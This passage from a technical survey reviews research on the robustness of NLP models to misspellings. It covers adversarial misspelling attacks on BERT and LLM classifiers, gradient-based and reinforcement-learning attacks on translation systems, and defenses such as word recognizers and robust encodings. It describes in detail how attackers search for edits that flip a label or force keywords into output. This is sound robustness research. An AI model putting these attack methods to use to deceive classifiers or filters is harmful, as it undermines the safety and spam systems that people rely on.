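Corrupting one verse in ten brought almost 80% of the possible gain with no loss on clean text. Corrupting all of them added a little more but lowered the COMET score on clean text by 0.012, or 1.2 points on the scale Kocmi and colleagues used. If this version of COMET behaves like the one they studied, readers would usually notice a loss of that size. Chaoui and Khoury recommend corrupting half the verses as a compromise, but judging by their figures, 10% looks like the better choice for anyone who expects mostly clean text. A second model, originally trained to translate hieroglyphs, showed much the same pattern.

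These results concern only the drawback of training on noisy text. Chaoui and Khoury used the same program to make the errors in the training and test verses, so their experiment can't show whether the model would handle real scribes' mistakes better. Belinkov and Bisk's grid gives reason for caution, since their models also did very well on errors from a source seen in training but often failed on errors from other sources.

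Sperduti and Moreo raise the same concern about the whole approach in their survey. Training noise usually contains too much of some kinds of error and too little of others, no list of misspellings can be complete, and people's spelling habits change after training ends. Work on new methods has slowed since large language models arrived, so the best evidence that training on synthetic noise helps models handle human errors is still a 2019 experiment by Karpukhin and colleagues. They used small models and inserted real misspellings into otherwise clean talks.

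## Misspellings chosen to fool a classifier, and word recognizers as a defense

The researchers who trained models on noisy text tested them on errors that nobody had chosen to fool the model, whereas a spammer chooses misspellings for that purpose. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, measured how much accuracy a text classifier loses when someone searches for the most damaging misspelling, and proposed a second model that corrects the text before it reaches the classifier. They worked mostly with a version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank that contains sentences from movie reviews labeled positive or negative. One review calls a film "relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness". Changing "beautiful" to "beuatiful" was enough to switch the predicted label from positive to negative, and so was changing "downbeat"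 to "dwnbeat".

### Worst-case accuracy

Worst-case accuracy is the share of inputs for which every allowed edit leaves the label right:

worst-case accuracy = average over texts s of [ min over s′ in A(s) of 1(C(s′) = y) ]

A(s) is the set of edited versions of s that the attacker may use, C(s′) is the classifier's label for one of them, y is the correct label, and 1(…) equals 1 when the two labels agree and 0 when they don't. The minimum is 0 if any version gets the wrong label, so a review with 1,000 allowed versions counts as a failure even if the classifier labels 999 correctly.

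The result depends on what A(s) contains. Pruthi and colleagues allowed four edits: swapping two neighboring letters, dropping a letter, adding one, and replacing one with a letter from a neighboring key. They allowed changes only to the inner letters of a word, and none to words of fewer than four letters or very common words such as "with". These limits follow the reading research, which found that people read jumbled words best when the first and last letters stay in place.

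For attacks with one edit, Pruthi and colleagues tried every allowed edit in the review until one changed the label. Trying every pair of edits would take far more trials, since a review with 1,000 possible single edits has roughly half a million pairs. For two edits, they instead kept the single edit that left the classifier least confident, then tried every allowed edit on the remaining words, which takes about 2,000 trials for such a review. This method misses pairs of edits that do harm only in combination, so the true accuracy under two edits may be lower than the one they report. Other attacks, such as HotFlip, use the model's gradients to find a harmful edit in fewer trials.

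Real spammers can rarely run thousands of trials against someone else's filter, so most attackers would do less damage than the figures show. The figures are still a lower bound on the damage an attacker could do within the same rules.

| Classifier | No attack | One letter | Two letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, whole words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| Recurrent network, words and letters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% |
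| Recurrent network, letters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| BERT, subwords | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |

Random guessing would get about 50% accuracy on a task with two labels. Editing two letters pushed every classifier below that, which is possible because the attacker checks the model's answer before choosing an edit.

BERT was the best classifier on clean text and lost the most accuracy under attack, while the plain word-level network held up best. Almost any misspelling of "beautiful" gives a word-level model the same unknown-word placeholder, so the attacker can only delete the word, in effect, or occasionally turn it into another real word. A subword or letter model receives each misspelling as a different input. Adding one letter inside "beautiful" gives about 200 misspellings, and the attacker needs only one that changes the label. The number of options also explains which edits did the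 most harm. Against BERT, adding a single letter cut accuracy to 46.2% and hitting a wrong key cut it to 54.3%, compared with 59.2% for dropping a letter and 64.1% for swapping two letters.

Pruthi and colleagues checked whether the attack had changed the reviews' correct sentiment labels. They examined 50 reviews that the classifier got wrong after the attack and 50 unaltered ones. The original label still fit 48 of the attacked reviews and 49 of the unaltered ones. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that the edits confused people.

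### Training against the attack

Pruthi and colleagues first tried two ways of training BERT to withstand the attack. The simpler one, random augmentation, added an equal number of reviews with one random edit each to the training set. Under the one-letter attack, this model scored 41.0%, nearly 5 points below undefended BERT. In adversarial training, they searched for edits that fooled the current model, trained it on those, and repeated the cycle until accuracy under attack stopped improving on held-out reviews. That model scored 47.0%, 1.2 points above undefended BERT. Under the two-letter attack, both models did worse than undefended BERT, scoring 15.8% and 20.2%.

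Both methods reduced the training error, but the gains didn't carry over to attacks on words that were new at test time. The models had seen some misspellings of some words, and the attacker could choose others. The training signal is also indirect, because a sentiment label doesn't identify the word that "dwnbeat" stands for.

### How the word recognizer works

Their own defense puts a word recognizer in front of the classifier, which stays unchanged. Sperduti and Moreo call such arrangements double-step methods, and note that many industrial systems already run a spelling corrector before a program designed for clean text. One recognizer can serve several classifiers, and it needs no labels because it can be trained to restore clean text that has been deliberately misspelled.

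The recognizer builds on a design from *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network* (Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues, 2016). It first turns each word into a vector with three parts, which mark the first letter, count the inner letters regardless of order, and mark the last letter. For "University", the first part marks U, the middle part counts two i's and one each of e, n, r, s, t and v, and the last part marks y. Pruthi and colleagues used 66 characters, so their vectors have 198 entries.

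Jumbling a word's inner letters doesn't change its vector, so "Uinervtisy" gets the same vector as "University". Dropping or adding an inner letter changes one count by one. Unlike meanChar, the letter-averaging system of Belinkov and Bisk, this representation distinguishes "chien" from "niche", because their outer letters differ, but it gives "from" and "form" the same vector.

A recurrent network then processes the sentence word by word. Pruthi and colleagues' version runs in both directions, so each prediction can use the words on either side, which is how the model can tell "from" from "form". For each position, the network assigns a probability to every word in a fixed vocabulary, and the most probable word goes to the classifier. Pruthi and colleagues trained it on movie reviews in which they had applied one of the four edits to each word.

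Sakaguchi and colleagues had tested the design on the Penn Treebank, a standard English corpus, with one error in nearly every word of four letters or more. It restored 99.0% of words with jumbled inner letters, 96.7% with an added letter and 85.7% with a dropped one. Enchant, a common spelling checker, restored 57.2%, 88.5% and 37.0%. Dropped letters are the hardest because the result is often ambiguous. "Place" without its l is "pace", and "mss" could be "mess", "mass" or "miss". The network corrected the Cambridge chain message with a single mistake, "research" for "researcher". A convolutional network that worked from ordered letters turned "the olny iprmoetnt tihng" into "the tony Vermont timing".

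As Pruthi and colleagues point out, those tests covered only words in the recognizer's vocabulary. A recognizer that knew ten words could score 100% by that method. In the movie reviews, 5.25% of test words never occurred in the training text, and rare words are exactly where an attacker would look. The recognizer outputs "unknown" for many of them, and Pruthi and colleagues compared three fallbacks for that case:

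- Pass-through sends the word on as written, misspelled or not.
- The neutral fallback replaces it with "a", a word about equally common in positive and negative reviews.
- The background fallback asks a second recognizer with a vocabulary of 78,000 words, trained on 54,000 reviews from the film site IMDB.

The background recognizer alone got 8.7% of words wrong, and the combination got 6.9% wrong. A recognizer with more words to choose from makes more mistakes, so it works best as a backup for words outside the smaller one's vocabulary.

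### Why the most accurate recognizer was not the safest

In the table, word error is the share of words a recognizer gets wrong when nearly every longer word is misspelled. After the Deadline is the best free spelling checker Pruthi and colleagues found. The other defenses are the recognizer with its three fallbacks. The classifier is BERT throughout.

| Defense | Word error | Sensitivity | No attack | One letter | Two letters |
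|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| After the Deadline | 11.2% | – | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Pass-through | 10.2% | 30.3% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Background | 6.9% | 14.7% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Neutral | 10.6% | 11.3% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Every recognizer did far better than adversarial training. But the neutral fallback, which had the highest word error of the three, gave the best protection. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a second property, sensitivity. A recognizer can turn many misspellings of one word into many different outputs, and each of these is another chance for the attacker. Sensitivity measures the share of distinct outputs:

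sensitivity = average over texts s of [ number of distinct values among V(W(s₁′)), …, V(W(sₙ′)) ] / n

where s₁′ to sₙ′ are the n misspelled versions of s, W is the recognizer, and V turns its output into the classifier's input.

Dropping one inner letter from "gripping" in the invented review "a gripping film" gives five different misspellings. Suppose the recognizer corrects two of them and outputs "unknown" for the other three, and the background model restores one of those three and guesses the other two wrong.

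| Misspelling | Pass-through | Neutral | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| griping | gripping | gripping | gripping |
| grippng | gripping | gripping | gripping |
| grippig | grippig | a | gripping |
| grpping | grpping | a | grouping |
| gipping | gipping | a | gaping |
| Correct outputs | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Distinct outputs | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Sensitivity | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

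The background fallback restores the most words here, but it also lets the attacker try "a grouping film" and "a gaping film" on the classifier. With the neutral fallback, the attacker can only produce "a a film".

Sensitivity also depends on the function V. A word-level classifier gives "grippig", "grpping" and "gipping" the same placeholder, so the pass-through column would have two distinct inputs and a sensitivity of 0.4. The measured sensitivity for word-level classifiers was 11.3% with either pass-through or neutral and 13.1% with the background fallback. The background fallback also gave the word-level network the lowest accuracy under the one-letter attack, 59.6% against 63.2% for each of the other two.

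Sensitivity figures are comparable only within one kind of edit, because the number of possible edits, n, varies so much between kinds. An eight-letter word has at most five swaps of inner letters but more than 150 possible insertions. A recognizer that corrected all of them would get a sensitivity of at least 1/5 for swaps and less than 1/150 for insertions. The neutral fallback's sensitivity was 17.5% for swaps and 0.8% for insertions, but swaps did not lower BERT's score with that fallback, which was 88.3% whether the attacker swapped letters in zero, one or two words.

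The evidence that the neutral fallback beats the background one is weaker than it looks in the table. Defended BERT's scores in the last two columns are all whole or half percentages, as they would be for a sample of 200 reviews, and a lead of 2 points would then be four reviews. The neutral fallback is probably still better, because it also led by 1.3 to 1.8 points in each of the tests where the attacker could only drop letters, only add letters or only hit wrong keys. The reason for its lead is less certain, since the three fallbacks differ in more than sensitivity.

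All three fallbacks slightly lowered BERT's accuracy on clean reviews, the neutral one by 2 points. The drop was larger when Pruthi and colleagues tested paraphrase detection, where the model decides whether two sentences mean the same. On 200 pairs, the neutral fallback reduced clean accuracy from 89.0% to 84.0% because it changed correctly spelled names. Pass-through did not lower accuracy on clean pairs, and it scored 84.5% under the one-letter attack, compared with 82.5% for the neutral fallback and 60.0% for no defense. Replacing a rare word with "a", as the neutral fallback does, does little harm in a movie review, where a few strong adjectives usually determine the label. In translation, it would remove a proper name or the name of a drug from the sentence.

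Better correctors have helped only a little. *NeuSpell* (Jayanthi, Pruthi and Neubig, 2020) added vectors from a large pretrained language model to the recognizer, which gives it more information about context. Under the two-letter attack, accuracy rose from 52.4% to 58.0% with the word-level classifier and from 39.8% to 41.0% with the letter-level one. The paper compares its recognizer only with the pass-through version. The older recognizer with the neutral fallback had already reached 48.4% with the letter-level classifier, so limiting the attacker's options helped that classifier more than improving the corrections did.

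### Giving every typo of a word the same code

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) takes the idea of sensitivity further. It groups the vocabulary into clusters and replaces every word with the code of its cluster, instead of trying to restore the original word. If a word and all its allowed typos have the same code, an attacker who uses one of those typos doesn't change the classifier's input.

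Their example uses five words: "at", "aunt", "abet", "abrupt" and "about". The typo "aut" could come from "at" or "aunt", so unless those two share a code, a typo can change the code of one of them. "Aet" could likewise come from "at" or "abet". Putting all five words in one cluster prevents such changes, but the classifier can then no longer tell "about" from "at". Giving each word its own code preserves these distinctions but leaves the classifier vulnerable to typos.

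Jones and colleagues call the two goals stability and fidelity and write each as a formula. Stability is

stability = − Σ ρ(w) · |B(w)|

where ρ(w) is the share of ordinary text that a word w makes up, and |B(w)| is the number of different codes that its typos can lead to. The score is best when that number is 1 for every word. Fidelity measures how far each word lies from the average of its cluster, with frequent words counting for more. For a cluster of two words with frequencies p and q, the formula reduces to a loss of 2pq / (p + q), roughly twice the frequency of the rarer word when the other is much more common.

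If "at" made up 5 words in a thousand, "about" 2 in a thousand and "abet" 1 in a million, the loss from merging "at" with "abet" would be about 2 in a million. The loss from merging "at" with "about" would be about 2.9 in a thousand, over 1,000 times as much. The method therefore tends to merge rare words into common ones and keep common words apart. It starts with each word in its own cluster and repeatedly makes the merge that most improves a weighted sum of the two scores, until no merge improves it.

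Jones and colleagues clustered 100,000 frequent English words this way. Each cluster's code is its most common word, so they could train BERT on the coded text in the usual way. A typo outside the vocabulary gets the code of the most frequent word it could have come from, so "aet" gets the same code as "at".

Jones and colleagues allowed a much stronger attack than Pruthi and colleagues, with one edit in every word instead of one or two in the whole text, though the first and last letters were still protected. Under these rules, "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 versions, and an average movie review has about 10⁹⁷. Nobody can test that many on an ordinary model, but the versions of most sentences produce only a handful of different code sequences. For 66% of the movie reviews, they produce exactly one. Jones and colleagues could therefore compute the exact worst-case accuracy by checking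 every sequence.

For the other systems, they used a limited search that goes through the sentence word by word, tries a few misspellings of each and keeps the five most harmful versions of the sentence so far. The table gives averages over six tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests. The tasks include classifying sentiment, detecting paraphrases and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

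| System | Clean text | Limited search | Every allowed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | – |
| BERT trained on random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% | – |
| Word recognizer, neutral fallback | 78.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Clusters for stability only | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Balanced clusters | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The balanced clusters beat the recognizer by 36 points, even though the recognizer faced only the limited search. The recognizer's true worst-case accuracy is probably well below 35.3%. The attack is harsh, with text like "thae mvie wis misreable", but on each of the six tasks, an attacker who could edit at most four words did as much harm to the clustered system as one who could edit every word.

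This defense lowered accuracy on clean text by 10 points overall. On MNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 84.6% to 69.1%, a loss that few people would accept for a system whose input contains mostly accidental typos. In the same tests, the word recognizer lowered clean accuracy by 8 points on average, compared with 2 on Pruthi and colleagues' movie reviews. On one small two-way inference task, it left BERT at 54.9% accuracy, not much better than chance.

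Defending against jumbled inner letters alone reduced clean accuracy much less, by under 5 points, to 81.4%. All scrambled forms of a word share their first letter, last letter and set of inner letters, so these can serve as the word's code, as in the semi-character representation. Words then share a code only if they are scrambles of each other. No scramble could lower accuracy further, while a limited search for scrambles reduced ordinary BERT to 15.7%.

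### A space in the wrong place

Such guarantees hold only for the edits on the list. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, tested both defenses with an attack called Charmer and report that they work only if the attacker follows a strict set of rules. With all the rules in force, 0.96% of attacks succeeded, but relaxing a single rule could raise that to 98.09%.

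The rules forbid inserting or deleting spaces, though attackers do it in practice. This would matter because both defenses process text one word at a time. "Grip ping" consists of two correctly spelled words, so a recognizer has no misspelling to repair, and the code for "gripping" is never produced.

Charmer puts a space at each position in the text in turn, keeps the positions where this hurts the classifier most, tries every character there and applies the most harmful change. It repeats this until the label changes. On a news classification task, it fooled BERT 98.5% of the time with an average of 3.7 edits, whereas Pruthi and colleagues' search succeeded 90.0% of the time with 6.3 edits. It also succeeded more than 95% of the time against Llama 2 and Vicuna, two large language models used as classifiers. An earlier form of adversarial training, which trained models against attacks that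 replace whole tokens, made them slightly easier to fool with single-character changes.

The four edits of Pruthi and colleagues and the word-by-word rule of Jones and colleagues come from research on what people can read easily. Most readers would also understand "grip ping", where a space splits the word, so a realistic set of edits has to include more than either allows.

### Correcting real misspellings

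A corrector can also introduce errors into correct text. Jayanthi and colleagues tested ten correctors on essays and other writing by learners of English. Their largest set contains nearly 70,000 real misspellings, or 6.8% of all words, so 93.2% of the words are right before any correction.

| Corrector | Misspellings corrected | Words right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Aspell, a free spelling checker | 48.7% | 68.0% |
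| JamSpell, a checker that uses nearby words | 68.9% | 97.2% |
| Semi-character recognizer | 76.7% | 96.0% |
| BERT trained as a corrector | 79.1% | 93.4% |

BERT repaired the most misspellings of these four but barely improved the text overall. Judging by the two columns together, it spoiled between 5% and 6% of the words that were already right. The semi-character recognizer spoiled about 2.6% and JamSpell about 0.7%. Aspell did much more harm than good. A corrector therefore improves a text only if the text contains enough errors, and the better models do not always break even at the lowest error rate.

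The kind of errors in the training text also matters, as it does in noise training. When Jayanthi and colleagues trained the semi-character recognizer on random letter changes, it corrected 64.2% of the learners' misspellings. Training on a mix of listed human misspellings and letter confusions from a search engine's logs raised this to 76.0%.

### Correction before translation

Peters and Martins put two spelling correctors in front of four translation systems. JamSpell handles more than 10,000 tokens a second on a laptop. The other corrector, mT5, is a multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters that they trained further on the misspelled text from NeuSpell. It uses a longer context than JamSpell and can write words outside any fixed list, but it is much slower and sometimes invents text. The translation systems were OPUS, a family of small models that each cover one language pair; NLLB,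 a multilingual model; Tower, an open language model tuned for translation; and GPT-3.5.

Both correctors repaired much of the damage from synthetic errors. With a swap in every English word, the text scored 40.0 on chrF against the original. JamSpell raised this to 75.5 and mT5 to 85.8. Dropped letters were harder to correct, as they had been for the semi-character recognizer. JamSpell reached only 63.5 on them, and mT5 reached 83.2.

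Correcting the text with mT5 helped the weakest system, OPUS, most in translation from English into French. When at least half the words contained an error, correction raised its score by more than 40 COMET points. This was a much better result than in the 2018 spelling-checker test, where Google's checker recovered at most about a third of the loss. NLLB and Tower gained less because typos had hurt their translations less. GPT-3.5's score fell slightly because it handled misspelled text so well that the corrector's mistakes outweighed its repairs.

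On clean sentences, mT5 lowered the COMET score by at most 0.11 points and JamSpell by at most half a point. Judging by Kocmi and colleagues' figures, readers might just notice JamSpell's worst losses but not mT5's.

The Reddit comments of MTNT gave the opposite result. The table shows COMET scores for translation from English into French. For the last row, Peters and Martins picked the best of the three translations of each sentence, which they could do only because they had the reference translations.

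| Source text | OPUS | NLLB | Tower | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 77.51 | 79.20 | 80.65 | 81.33 |
| Corrected by JamSpell | 76.42 | 78.09 | 79.17 | 79.68 |
| Corrected by mT5 | 76.41 | 77.88 | 79.34 | 80.16 |
| Best of the three | 78.65 | 80.11 | 81.59 | 82.16 |

Correction lowered the score of every system by at least a point, including OPUS, which had gained so much on synthetic errors. Only about 2 in 100 tokens in these Reddit comments are misspelled. If the semi-character recognizer behaved on Reddit as it did on learners' essays, it would correct 1.7 words in every 100 and introduce errors into 2.5. Judging by its results on the essays, JamSpell should have produced a small gain, so it probably makes more mistakes on Reddit by taking slang and jargon for errors. Peters and Martins point out that neither corrector's training data came from social media.

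With Tower as the translator, mT5's corrections improved 29.2% of the translations and worsened 34.5%, while JamSpell's improved 9.4% and worsened 23.8%. Correcting only the sentences that benefit would raise the score by about a point, as the last row of the table shows. Training OPUS and NLLB further on MTNT's own sentence pairs raised their scores to 79.37 and 80.85, which is higher than perfect selection would raise them.

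## Attacks on sequence-to-sequence models

An attack on a classifier succeeds when it changes the label, but a translation system is a sequence-to-sequence model, a network that maps one sequence of text to another, and has no label to change. One of the German–English systems discussed below chooses from 66,000 output words, which gives about 10⁹⁶ possible strings of twenty words. Almost any edit to the source changes a word or two of the output. *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) didn't test attacks that aim only to change the output, because its method succeeds at that every time.

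An attacker must therefore choose what kind of damage to aim for. The table illustrates the main goals with an invented sentence that a system translates, before the attack, as "the doctor says that the new drug is not safe for young children".

| Goal | An output that would achieve it |
|---|---|
| Lower the score | the doctor says that drug drug is new for the young |
| Change the word at every position | our children need no medicine from this old woman during any winter |
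| Remove "not" | the doctor says that the new drug is safe for young children |
| Replace "drug" with "toy" | the doctor says that the new toy is not safe for young children |
| Make "police" appear somewhere | the doctor says that the police are not safe for young children |

A mistranslation can be harmful even when its BLEU score is high. The output without "not" reverses the doctor's advice but still gets a BLEU score of 77 when compared with the original output. In 2017 Israel arrested a Palestinian after Facebook's translation system turned his Arabic "good morning" into "attack them". According to Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, the system had mistaken one word for another that differs by one character. They point out that "fish bicycle" would have been a much less harmful mistranslation, though BLEU would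 score the two alike.

### Estimating the effect of a letter change

Trying every possible edit is feasible for a short movie review and a fast classifier, but a translation model is slower and the goals above can take several edits. Ebrahimi and colleagues instead use the model's parameters to estimate the effect of each edit. They build on HotFlip, which the same group introduced for text classifiers.

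The attack uses the loss J(x, y) = −log p(y | x), which is high when the model gives the correct translation y a low probability. Each letter of the source x enters the model as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the entry for that letter and 0 in the entries for all other letters. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to these entries, using the same method as in training. The result is a number for every position and every letter, equal to the rate at which the loss would rise if that entry increased slightly.

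Replacing the letter a with b lowers the entry for a from 1 to 0 and raises the entry for b from 0 to 1. The estimated change in the loss is the gradient times the difference between the two one-hot vectors, which leaves just two terms:

J(x with b) − J(x with a) ≈ ∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾

Suppose that at the first u in "beautiful" the gradient is 0.3 for u, 0.1 for o and 1.5 for k. Changing u to k should then raise the loss by 1.2, and changing it to o should lower the loss by 0.2. A sentence of 100 characters with an alphabet of 100 symbols has 9,900 possible replacements. Testing each would take 9,900 runs of the model, but one forward and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effects of all of them.

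The other edits are combinations of replacements. Swapping two letters replaces both. Inserting a letter pushes the rest of the word one place to the right, so turning "across" into "accross" replaces r with c, o with r and the first s with o, and puts an s in the empty place at the end. Deleting a letter moves the rest to the left in the same way. The attacker adds up the estimates for all the replacements in each edit.

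A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and swapping a letter is a larger one, so the estimate can be far off. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested it by making, in every word of the German test set, the replacement with the largest estimated increase in loss. The estimated and actual increases had a rank correlation of 0.61, where 1 would mean they ranked the sentences identically. The estimate is good enough to pick promising edits but not to predict how much harm each one will do.

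The loss an attacker uses depends on the goal of the attack. To lower the translation's score, the attacker looks for edits that raise the loss of the whole translation. To remove a word, they raise the loss of that word alone, and to replace it, they lower the loss of the new word at that position.

There are three ways to combine edits. The fastest makes the edit estimated to be best in every word at once. It is fast enough to use during training, though training then takes about three times as long. A greedy search makes one edit, recomputes the gradient and makes the next. Beam search does the same but keeps several versions of the sentence at each step. Ebrahimi and colleagues used it with five versions for the hardest goal, replacing a word.

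### Chosen edits against random ones

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a system of the same design as charCNN, trained on TED talks in French, German and Czech. They did not allow edits that produced another word in the vocabulary, such as "nackt" ("naked") for "nacht" ("night"), because a system should translate such a word as written. Their white-box attacker used the gradient to choose edits, while their black-box attacker chose them at random. The table gives BLEU scores after one edit in every word. Without an attack, and with slightly more thorough decoding, the system scored 37.5 in French, 31.8 in German and 26.4 in Czech.

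| Edit in every word | French, chosen | French, random | German, chosen | German, random | Czech, chosen | Czech, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a letter | 4.3 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Insert a letter | 4.7 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| Delete a letter | 5.0 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| Swap two letters | 4.9 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 6.1 | 5.8 |

Choosing errors with the gradient did hardly more damage than choosing them at random. The gradient helped most with replacements, where the attacker has many letters to choose from, but for swaps in German and Czech the random attacker did slightly better. An error in every word ruins the translation however the errors are chosen, so a better choice could do almost no further damage. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that this is the wrong way to compare attackers on such a brittle system, and that attacks with a specific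 goal are a better test. Limiting both attackers to one or two edits per sentence would also have been informative.

Gradient-based attacks had a clear advantage at removing a chosen word from the output. The attacks could change up to 20% of the characters, and Ebrahimi and colleagues judged each attempt by how well it preserved the other words. They calculated the BLEU score of the new output against the original, then divided it by the score of a perfect attack, which replaces the chosen word with a placeholder and changes nothing else. An attack succeeds if this ratio reaches a threshold α.

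| Source language | Characters changed, chosen | Characters changed, random | Queries, chosen | Queries, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.9 | 7.7 | 2,300 | 8,900 |
| German | 1.9 | 6.5 | 1,900 | 7,800 |
| Czech | 1.5 | 5.3 | 1,200 | 6,100 |

The character counts are averages over all attempts that removed the word, regardless of what happened to the rest of the sentence. The query counts are probably totals for the whole test set, because multiplying 1,100 sentences by the number of edits gives about the same figures. If so, the white-box attack needed only about two queries per sentence. It also removed a word cleanly more often, but both attacks took about the same time to run because computing and sorting gradients is slow.

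The comparison overstates the value of access to the parameters, because the black-box attacker in these tests made random edits and didn't search for harmful ones. An attacker without gradients would do better by submitting many versions of a sentence and keeping the most harmful, as Pruthi and colleagues did with movie reviews.

Replacing one word with another was much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues mostly tried to make the system choose its second most likely word. When they aimed for the hundredth most likely word, the success rate was less than a tenth as high. In one successful attack, changing "Psychotherapeut" to "Psy6hothearpeiut" turned "therapist" into "psychopath" in the translation. To turn "competition" into "throwaway", the attack rewrote "Wettbewerb" as "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt", which no German reader would recognize.

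The system's translations were also poor before the attack. It had described the psychotherapist, who is also a violin maker, as "a wizard maker and a therapist's therapist". In another example, changing "Auguste" to "Afuiguste" turned a patient's name into "Rutgers", but the original translation had already placed her in France instead of Frankfurt and in 1931 instead of 1901. These examples show that the attack works on a small research system, and a better translator might have resisted some of the changes.

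### Replacing words with Seq2Sick

Cheng and colleagues changed whole words instead of letters. Their method, Seq2Sick, doesn't pick one word at a time. It searches all positions of the sentence together by shifting the vector xᵢ of each source word by some amount δᵢ and adjusting the shifts step by step with the gradient. It minimizes

L(x + δ) + λ₁ · Σ ‖δᵢ‖ + λ₂ · Σ (distance from xᵢ + δᵢ to the nearest word vector)

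where L measures how far the attack is from its goal, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the two penalties.

The first penalty keeps the number of changed words small by adding up the lengths of the shifts. It is called group lasso because it treats all the numbers in one word's shift as a group. The more common penalty on squared lengths is almost zero for very small shifts, so nearly every word ends up with a small shift. A penalty on plain lengths grows at the same rate for small shifts as for large ones, so the method sets a word's shift to exactly zero unless changing the word helps the attack enough to outweigh the penalty.

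The other difficulty is that most points between word vectors don't correspond to any word. Cheng and colleagues first tried finding the best shifts and then rounding each shifted vector to the nearest word, but this failed on all 100 news sentences they tried. Seq2Sick instead moves the vectors back to real words after every step, a method called projected gradient descent. The second penalty keeps the search away from regions where the nearest word is far away.

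They tested two goals. The non-overlapping attack tries to change the output word at every position. The loss adds up, over all positions, how far the score of the original word is above the score of its best competitor. The keyword attack tries to make a chosen word appear anywhere in the output. For a keyword k, the loss is

L = min over positions t of max( −ε, best score of any other word at t − score of k at t )

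The minimum lets the attack place the keyword at whichever position is easiest, and ε sets the margin by which the keyword must outscore other words. With several keywords, two could compete for the same position, so once a keyword has the highest score at a position, the method excludes the others from it.

Cheng and colleagues attacked two recurrent networks that read whole words, one that summarized news sentences into headlines and one that translated short English image descriptions into German. The summarization figures in the table are for 1,000 news sentences from Gigaword, averaging 30 words each. The 500 image descriptions average 11.5 words.

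| Goal | Summaries, success | Words changed | Translations, success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New word at every position | 86.0% | 2.2 | 89.4% | 3.5 |
| One keyword | 99.8% | 2.0 | 100.0% | 1.8 |
| Two keywords | 96.5% | 5.0 | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| Three keywords | 43.0% | 8.9 | 69.6% | 5.3 |

The results on two other sets of news texts were similar. The changes were small for headlines but large for translations, where the non-overlapping attack replaced 30% of the words and the three-keyword attack replaced 46%. The non-overlapping goal is also easier than it sounds, because a word may reappear at a different position. One attack turned the headline "asia 's leaders are a man of the world" into "a vision for the world", which counts as a complete change even though three of its five words are in the original.

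Some of the keyword results are weaker evidence of vulnerability than the success rates suggest. The attack put the word "dog" into an English sentence about two men in swim trunks to get the German for "dog sits" into the translation. It inserted "detectives", "apprehended" and "cops" to get "police arrest" into headlines. A system that writes "Hund" for "dog" is translating correctly, so these cases count as failures only if the changed source still means the same as the original.

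Cheng and colleagues conclude that sequence-to-sequence models are "more robust" than image classifiers. They argue that a picture can be changed invisibly, whereas a changed word is easy to notice. They also argue that an image classifier has perhaps ten or 1,000 categories to confuse, while forcing a translation model to produce one particular sentence is hard and sometimes impossible. Both arguments support the comparison with image classifiers, but the first applies equally to text classifiers, and the second helps a translation model only against an attacker who wants a particular output. Cheng and colleagues themselves report that an earlier method could change a translation with a single word 98.8% of the time.

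The attack's success also depends on the translator's design. Its success rate for one keyword fell by 17% when the target was a transformer that reads subwords. This was a side experiment, but it is relevant because most newer translation systems are transformers.

### An attacker trained by reward

Both of these attacks need the gradient for every new sentence. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, trained a separate network, called the agent, to attack the translator. The agent goes through a source sentence from left to right and decides at each token whether to replace it. Replacements come from the tokens with the closest vectors in the translator's own embedding table.

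The agent learns by trial and error through reinforcement learning. At each step, a second network, the discriminator, checks whether the altered source still matches the correct translation, and the agent gets a small reward if it does. If every sentence in a batch fails this check, the attempt ends with a penalty. At the end of each sentence, the agent gets a larger reward based on the percentage by which its changes lowered the BLEU score. The agent and discriminator train in turns until the discriminator does little better than chance.

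Training the agent took about 30 hours on one graphics card. The trained agent needs only source sentences, whereas the gradient search that Zou and colleagues used for comparison also needs a reference translation of each one. The agent was much faster at attacking 800 Chinese sentences. The table gives BLEU scores for transformer systems. The gradient search replaced about a fifth of the tokens, and the random errors are of the kind Karpukhin and colleagues used for training. The number in brackets is people's average rating, from 0 to 5, of how close the altered source stayed to the original in meaning.

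| Translation | No attack | Agent | Gradient search | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | 44.1 | 35.5 (3.8) | 35.5 (3.9) | 34.4 (1.5) |
| English–German | 29.1 | 19.3 (3.8) | 18.3 (3.7) | 18.8 (2.4) |
| English–French | 34.7 | 21.3 (3.8) | 23.0 (3.7) | 24.0 (2.3) |

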